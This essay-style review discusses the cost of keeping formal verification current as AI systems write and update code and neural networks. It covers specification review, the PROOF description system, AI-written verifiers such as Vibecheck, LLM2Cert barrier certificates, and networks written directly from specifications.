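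De Moura's best idea for upkeep is to use a simple, slow program as the specification. The AI writes a fast version and proves that both always give the same result. Engineers can then optimise the fast version as often as they like, and nobody has to review the specification again until the program's purpose changes.

Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean with little human guidance. It then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, for files under one gibibyte. This guarantee is useful, but the specification leaves a lot out. A program that copied the file without compressing it would satisfy the same theorem. Someone has to look for such gaps, and look again whenever the theorem changes.

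De Moura also warns that proofs found by automatic solvers often break when the solver changes or when developers reword a specification without changing its meaning. This is a reason to use proof assistants, in which an AI system can see and adjust each step. But the s2n proofs relied on a solver and needed only three manual updates in about a year, so careful design can prevent much of this breakage.

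### Who checks the specification

Kleppmann and de Moura both accept that the hard part will move from proofs to specifications. Their critics think this leaves more work than enthusiasts suggest. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise part of the company's own software and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but think it doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct, because a proof covers only the model and specification that someone chose. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells expertise in this area, but their argument doesn't depend on their employer.

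A design can also be right when the code is wrong. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, teaches TLA+, a language for describing systems as sequences of states. An engineer can use it to state that two traffic lights are never green together, or that a light eventually turns yellow. Wayne's main objection to the excitement about verification is that engineers need a property before they can verify it, and TLA+ can't express some of the properties they care about. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but not reassured by the words "formally verified", because people use them for very different guarantees.

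In July 2025, engineers at Category Labs, a blockchain developer, took four person-weeks to prove by hand that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fees. They now think AI agents might do more than 95% of that proof. At the same pace, the remaining 5% would take one working day. Engineers would still have had to decide what to prove and confirm that the model in the proof matched the running system.

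AI also produces more code, and therefore more specifications to review. At 10,000 updates a year, the budget's 2% comes to 200 reviews, or 600 hours. At 100,000 updates, it comes to 6,000 hours, more than three full-time employees work in a year. Cheaper tokens don't reduce these hours. Reading a specification takes less skill than writing a proof, so more people could learn to do it, but reviewers also need to know what the software is for.

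Kleppmann suggests that AI could translate between formal specifications and ordinary language, and considers the risk of losing something in translation manageable. This would make review faster. But if the same model writes the code, the specification and the plain-language summary, one misunderstanding can appear in all three, and a reviewer who reads only the summary could not detect it.

### Updating the specification first

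*From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents PROOF, a system that lets engineers edit a description of the software and leave the code to a language model. A model first describes every function in a fixed format, with fields for its purpose, inputs and outputs, the functions it calls, the data it changes and how it handles errors. Two descriptions are linked when one function calls the other. The core module of Flask, a popular tool for building websites, has 436 functions joined by 1,016 calls.

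PROOF then tests whether the descriptions are complete. A model rebuilds the code from them without seeing the original, and the system runs the original's tests on the result:

fidelity = tests that both versions pass / tests that the original passes

If the original passes 480 tests and the rebuilt version passes 468 of those, fidelity is 97.5%. The system corrects the code and the descriptions until the rebuilt version passes all 480.

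To make an update, PROOF finds the descriptions that a request affects and proposes an edit to them. After an engineer reviews and approves the edit, the model changes the code to match. This keeps the specification up to date with the code, and reviewers read a few sentences of English instead of a program.

Zhang and colleagues say that the system proves the two versions equivalent, but passing the same tests isn't a proof. They acknowledge that checking every input is impossible in practice and that the test suite only approximates it. Behaviour that no test covers can disappear without affecting the fidelity score. Two readers, or a reader and a model, can also understand the same sentence in an English description differently.

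Reviewing descriptions may not be cheap either. If an engineer paid $100 an hour spends five minutes approving the description of each of 10,000 updates a year, the review costs about $83,000. That is a sixth of the cost of reading the code, but more than the $60,000 it would cost to review only the 2% of updates that alter a formal specification. Owners could use PROOF's descriptions for most of a program and formal specifications for the parts where a fault would do serious harm.

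### Verifiers written by AI

A neural network's owner has a different bill, since most of the cost of re-verification is computation.

That computation is already affordable for small networks. The main track of the 2026 verification competition had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, the time limits added up to 132 hours. At an illustrative $2.50 an hour for a suitable machine, running one tool on every problem would cost at most $330, or about 10 cents per problem. But some problems run out of time, and even the winner left 6% of all the problems unsolved. For a much larger network, no realistic amount of money would buy enough computation.

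AI can help by writing better verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which came second in the competition, in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines known techniques, including several ways of computing bounds, with a branch-and-bound search for graphics processors that its developers think may be new. Their speed is impressive, since the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, grew out of a long series of research papers. But they could draw on those published methods, and Bak had years of experience with earlier verifiers.

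This makes it practical to write or adapt a verifier for one company's networks, which few companies could have justified before. A faster verifier also saves time when re-checking after every later update, though a constant-factor speedup still lets it handle only slightly larger networks.

Anyone who relies on an AI-written verifier also has to trust it, and Vibecheck's clean record covers only the problems in the competition. A verifier can misread the specification before it starts searching. The competition's old specification format had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own program to read it, and the programs differed in small ways. The organisers introduced a stricter format in 2026, with shared programs for reading it. Certificates would protect against errors in the search itself.

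### Certificates proposed by language models

A language model can also propose the key step of a proof for other tools to check. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems that change over time, such as a robot controlled by a formula. To show that the system never reaches a dangerous state, the model proposes a barrier function W, which must be zero or more wherever the system can start and negative wherever it is in danger. Whenever W is exactly zero, the system's motion must make it rise. Since the system starts where W is zero or more, it can then never reach a dangerous state.

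In the paper's running example, two numbers x₁ and x₂ describe the system. It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a circle of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed

W = 1 − x₁² − x₂²

which is zero on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The starting points are all inside that circle and the dangerous ones all outside it. Automatic solvers confirmed this and checked that the controller's commands stayed within their limits. They couldn't settle whether W always rises on the circle, because the system's equations include a cosine. A language model therefore wrote a Lean proof, which succeeded on the third attempt and showed that W rises there at a rate of at least 0.3.

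The method verified 81 of 105 problems (77%), compared with 60% when the model had one attempt and no feedback. Solvers alone could not complete the check for 22 of the 81.

Barrier functions are promising for re-verification because much of the work can be reused after the controller is updated. The conditions on the starting states and the unsafe states don't depend on the controller, so they still hold. In the example, changing the controller's command by a distance d changes the rate at which W rises on the circle by at most 2d. The old barrier therefore still works for any new controller whose commands on the circle differ from the old ones by less than 0.15 and stay within their limits.

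The controllers in LLM2Cert are short formulas, not neural networks. A verifier could probably bound how far the commands of a small network with two inputs differ from the formula's around the circle. A controller that steers from camera images would be much harder to verify, since the proof would need equations that describe those images.

### Networks written from a specification

If a language model writes a network's weights directly, the network can have a structure that makes it easy to verify. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 specifications for 30 new functions, such as check digits, routing tables, calendars and tax schedules. Claude wrote each network in a fresh session, without training data. They certified 25 of the 30 networks as exact on the first submission. The other five, all tax schedules, came within 11 cents of the correct tax at every whole-dollar income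 tested.

The certificates take little computation because the researchers can use what they know about each function. One network in their original set of 15 checks the last digit of a 16-digit card number, so it has 10¹⁶ possible inputs. But each digit adds between 0 and 9 to a running total, so the total can take only 145 values. Verification tracks those values one digit at a time and covers every input in a tenth of a second.

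For these functions, replacing all the weights takes little work. When a tax schedule changes, the model can write a new network from the new rules, and the owner can discard the old network and its proof. The new weights don't have to resemble the old ones. Mistakes are also easier to trace than in a trained network. One calendar network was off by a day on every date because the model had recalled one constant incorrectly, and changing that constant fixed the error.

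With this method, people still have to choose the right kind of check for each type of function, and the owner has to keep inputs within the certified range. The calendar network is exact for dates from 1600 to 2399, but outside that range it can return a wrong weekday without warning.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program is simpler when the rule stands alone. A written network makes more sense on a chip that runs only networks, or as an exact part of a larger model whose other parts are learned. Those learned parts would still need re-verification after each retraining, and engineers usually train them because nobody can write down the rules they should follow.
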